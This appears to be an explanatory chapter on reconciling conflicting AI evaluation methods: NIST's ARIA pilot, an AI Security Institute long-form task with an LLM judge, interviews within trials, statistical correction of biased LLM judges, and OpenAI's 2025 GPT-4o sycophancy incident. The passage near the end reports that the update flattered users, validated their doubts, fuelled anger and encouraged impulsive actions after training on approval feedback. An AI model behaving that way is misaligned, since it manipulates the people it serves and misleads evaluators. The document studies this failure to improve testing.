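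The last step is necessary even with 5,000 scores, because the criteria still come from 12 people. If the new owners send 62% of the drafts that pass the rubric and 58% of those that fail it, the rubric is a poor measure of what owners want, however accurately the judge applies it. The original 12 could not provide this check because they would probably approve of criteria they had supplied. New owners may also notice new faults, in which case the researchers have to revise the rubric and rescore the drafts.

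*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar order for studying AI in real settings. Evaluators first work with the people a system will affect to define goals and concepts, so that red teamers know where to look for failures. Field testing, in which ordinary people use the system under semi-controlled conditions, then shows how far those failures occur in regular use. Schwartz and colleagues want field tests to run over several sessions, with random assignment and hundreds or thousands of participants. They acknowledge that many people consider such work slow and expensive compared with benchmarking. *Reality Check* is a position paper and does not test the order it proposes.

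### Three tests of the same system

Evaluators can also apply several methods to one system and compare the results. NIST tried this in a pilot of its ARIA programme, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: planning trips, planning meals, and discussing television series without giving away the plot.

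For the meal planner, model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the application suggest forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet and stopped when they had what they needed. NIST (2025) had seven annotators judge 508 dialogues from the pilot, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. In one set of 964 judgements, the annotators could not say in 111 cases whether an application had broken its rules.

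*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) converted the answers for three of the applications into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse.

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application's overall score is the worst (highest) of its scores from the three methods. Each method produced the worst score for one application, so leaving out any method would have made one application look safer. Scores for different applications are not comparable, because the applications did different tasks.

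The meal planner did badly in model tests, which used fixed prompts, and fairly well in field tests with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model handles automated prompts poorly, or the prompts do not resemble what people ask. Their detailed scores, where lower is better, count against the first reason. Annotators also scored the field testers' conversations, giving them 3.56, which is worse than the users' own 2.03 but far better than the model tests' 6.30. On the basic question of whether the application worked, annotators gave the model tests 9.00 and the field tests 1.88.

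NIST could distinguish between the other two explanations by using a script to send the field testers' opening messages. The likely cause would be the automated delivery if the application still failed, and the original prompts if it did well.

Taking the highest score is a cautious rule, but it gives the most influence to the noisiest test. The meal planner's 6.30 came from eight fixed prompts. Even if all three tests measured the same risk, the highest of three noisy scores would on average be too high, for the same reason that a company gains by publishing the best of several Arena ratings. Greenberg and colleagues had only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, do not yet calculate uncertainty, and advise against using the scores to rank models.

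NIST continued this work by publishing a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, according to its list of publications. It also invited comments until October on TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework (NIST, 2026). UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes the framework as a four-stage method for designing tests around a system's real-world risks and goals.

### Between question sets and human trials

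Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every model, while short questions reveal little about whether a model can guide someone through a long job. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a test that falls between the two. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink ask a model for complete instructions for a scientific task. An expert would need several hours to write them. In their example, the model has to explain how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen.

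An LLM judge marks the instructions from 0 to 10 using an expert-written rubric. Each score requires everything that the lower scores require, and 5 or more means the plan is feasible. An otherwise excellent plan that lacks one early step therefore scores very low, so the judge also awards partial credit for each element. It marks every answer ten times, and the researchers use the median score.

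The judge rated 86% of the petunia plans by o1-preview, a 2024 model, as feasible. Two experts then checked a small random sample of the passing plans from several models and lowered the scores of more than 70%. If the same share of o1-preview's passing plans fell below the pass mark of 5, its success rate would be at most 26%. The actual rate could be higher, because some plans may have lost marks and still been feasible.

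Most disagreements between the experts and the judge were about the rubric's requirement that a plan name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. Many plans mentioned only a generic vector, which the judge tended to accept. Pencharz and colleagues see such a disagreement as a reason to revise the rubric. If the experts decide that the name doesn't matter, they can delete the requirement; otherwise, they can state explicitly that a generic vector fails.

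The check could reveal only cases where the judge was too lenient, because the experts saw none of the plans it had failed. Some of those plans may have been good, since the judge marks down any valid approach that the rubric does not cover. Rubrics also take a lot of work, little of which carries over to the next task.

Pencharz and colleagues think their test may predict how much a model helps people with written work, such as a plan or code. They are less sure about laboratory work, where people have to find out why an experiment failed. The later trial with novices in biology supports this caution, since models that did well on written questions gave people little measurable help in the laboratory.

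### Interviews inside a trial

A randomised trial can show that AI saved time on average without showing why, or for whom. Researchers can investigate both questions by interviewing some participants or watching them work. METR did this in its first programming trial, where screen recordings and developers' comments helped explain why AI had slowed the developers down.

Suppose a trial finds that a letter-writing assistant saves owners 10% of their time. The researchers interview ten owners who saved the most time and ten who saved none, before telling anyone the result. The first group often pasted in old emails from the supplier. Most of the others didn't know they could, and spent their time correcting the tone. The researchers then check the logs for all participants and find that letters with pasted emails took 25% less time than letters written without AI, while the other AI-assisted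 letters took about as long as those written without it.

This explanation is promising but untested, because owners who paste in old emails may also be better organised or be writing to suppliers they know well. The researchers could test it with a second trial in which the assistant asks a random half of the owners for old emails.

This kind of explanation is the main goal of realist evaluation, an approach from research on social programmes. Realist evaluators ask what works for whom, in what circumstances and why, instead of whether a programme works. They write down each explanation as a context, a mechanism and an outcome. Here the context is an owner with a long correspondence, the mechanism is that old emails show the assistant how the two firms talk to each other, and the outcome is less rewriting. This form is useful because evaluators can derive a prediction from it, in this case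 that owners writing to a new supplier should save little time.

Evaluators applying this approach to safety would examine when a model behaves well rather than whether it does. For example, a model might follow its rules in short conversations but break them during long tasks, and evaluators would look for the cause. The risk is that researchers can invent a context to explain almost any result. With enough subgroups, some will differ by chance, so an explanation drawn from one set of participants needs testing on another.

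### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Scoring thousands of outputs usually requires an LLM judge, and judges make systematic mistakes. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that they may favour an answer because of its position, its length or the model family that produced it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge's scores also rose when most of the examples in its instructions were marked as acceptable, but did not fall when most were marked as rejected. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual items.

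Many researchers try to build a less biased judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) instead accepts that the judge is biased and corrects the result. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, needs human labels for only a random subset of the outputs. For an average score, the formula is:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all outputs + (human mean − judge's mean on the labelled outputs)

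Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 1,000 letters. People label 100 of them, chosen at random, and accept 66%, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 100. The corrected share of acceptable letters is:

0.80 + (0.66 − 0.78) = 0.68

The estimate is slightly higher than the human figure of 0.66 because the judge rated the 100 labelled letters slightly worse than the full set.

The judge's contribution depends on how often it agrees with people about individual letters. Suppose it wrongly accepts 14 of the 100 and wrongly rejects two. The 95% interval for the corrected figure is then about 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.57 to 0.75 from the human labels alone. The interval for the judge's uncorrected figure would be much narrower, about 0.78 to 0.82, but centred on the wrong number.

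If the judge instead wrongly accepts 24 letters and wrongly rejects 12, the averages stay the same, so the corrected figure is still 0.68, but the interval widens to about 0.56 to 0.80. The researchers would have got a narrower interval by ignoring the judge. Newer versions of the method avoid most of this loss of precision by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's:

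effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all outputs))

In the example with 16 mistakes, ρ² is about 0.41, so the 100 labels are worth 100/(1 − 0.41 × 0.9), or about 158. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. With very many outputs, doubling the value of the labels requires a ρ² of 0.5. Hardt's limit means no correction can more than double their value when the model under test is as good as the judge.

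Arawjo's simulations show that high agreement with people does not make a judge's scores safe to use as they stand, though researchers often treat it as enough. For several common measures of agreement on five-point ratings, the risk of reporting a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. For example, a judge that adds a third of a point to every long letter will still agree closely with people. But if one assistant writes longer letters than another, the judge will consistently score it higher, and with enough letters a statistical test will report a difference even if the two assistants are equally good.

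Arawjo illustrates a similar problem with simulated data. A student adds rules for plain writing to an assistant, and the simulation sets the true gain at 1.5 points out of 25. A judge biased towards long answers scores 60 pairs of outputs and finds no benefit, rating the plain version 0.08 points lower (interval −1.15 to 0.98). The student labels 15 outputs from each version and finds agreement of 0.83 with the judge. After correction, the plain version is 1.43 points better (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

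### When the correction fails

The labelled outputs must be a random sample of those the researchers want to evaluate. If people label only letters that customers complained about, the judge's mistakes on them will not be typical. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that when the chance of labelling an item depends on its true value, even the human labels alone give a biased answer. Labels also go out of date, because a judge may make different mistakes on letters from a new model.

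Researchers should not use the same labels both to improve the judge and to correct its results. Suppose they reword the judge's instructions until it agrees with people on 95 of the 100 letters. Some of that improvement will be specific to those letters, so the correction will be too small for the other 900. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes intervals too narrow. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on separate data. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, and his software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15.

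Finally, the method adjusts the judge's scores towards the human labels, including mistaken ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgement is not a dependable gold standard, since people have biases and can overlook false information. If owners fail to notice invented debts, the corrected score will not reflect those errors either, so the developer would need people to check the facts.

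### A launch with good numbers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to choose between conflicting kinds of evidence in April 2025 about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update did well in most offline evaluations, which are tests on stored sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the experienced staff who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

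OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

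The A/B test also recorded users' impressions, including how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, so this was not simply a conflict between good numbers and bad impressions. OpenAI had added the same kind of feedback to the model's training, and believes this helped make it sycophantic. A model trained to earn approval is likely to get approval in a test, so the good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. The offline evaluations could not show whether the model had become sycophantic either, because none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

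OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy to its review, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

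It is reasonable to object to giving testers a veto, because these testers had not identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their unease looks perceptive partly because we now know what happened next. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Impressions can also be badly wrong, as when developers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time.

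The missing figure, how often testers feel uneasy about sound updates, matters a lot. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about eight of those. If they also feel uneasy about 36 of the 90 sound updates, only 18% of their warnings are correct, and a veto would stop 36 sound updates along with eight faulty ones. If they feel uneasy about only four or five sound updates, nearly two thirds of their warnings are correct. OpenAI could estimate these rates by recording testers' impressions before each launch and comparing them with what happens later.

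Even a warning that is usually wrong can justify more testing. Asking the testers for examples, and then looking for the same behaviour in a larger sample of conversations, would have taken a few days. That delay would have done little harm compared with a faulty release to hundreds of millions of people.

### What to do when methods disagree

The proposals and practices above suggest several rules for handling conflicting results.

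| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the worst result | NIST's overall risk score | The noisiest test can decide the outcome |
| Let a qualitative warning block a launch | OpenAI's new policy | Vague warnings may stop good updates |
| Treat one method as the standard and correct the other | Prediction-powered inference | The standard may itself be wrong |
| Find the cause and revise the test | The rubric for the petunia task | It takes time, and experts may still disagree |

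It makes sense to correct one method with another only if both are meant to measure the same thing. An LLM judge and a human rater who apply the same rubric should agree, so researchers can treat any difference between them as error and estimate it. If a red teamer finds that the model invented a debt, and 95% of owners in a field test are satisfied, the two results do not contradict each other. The fault exists, but most owners did not mind or notice it, and averaging the results would hide it.

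Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they could all make the same mistake. Five tests that all reward agreeable answers provide little more evidence than one. A single tester with a different perspective may therefore deserve more attention than the number of favourable results suggests, especially if they can point to specific conversations that others can check.

The right rule depends on how much harm a mistake could do. For a new font in the letter-writing assistant, a developer can follow the A/B test and reverse the change if people complain. For an update that might make the assistant invent debts, it is better to follow the worst credible result. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify trusting whichever method gave the more convenient answer.
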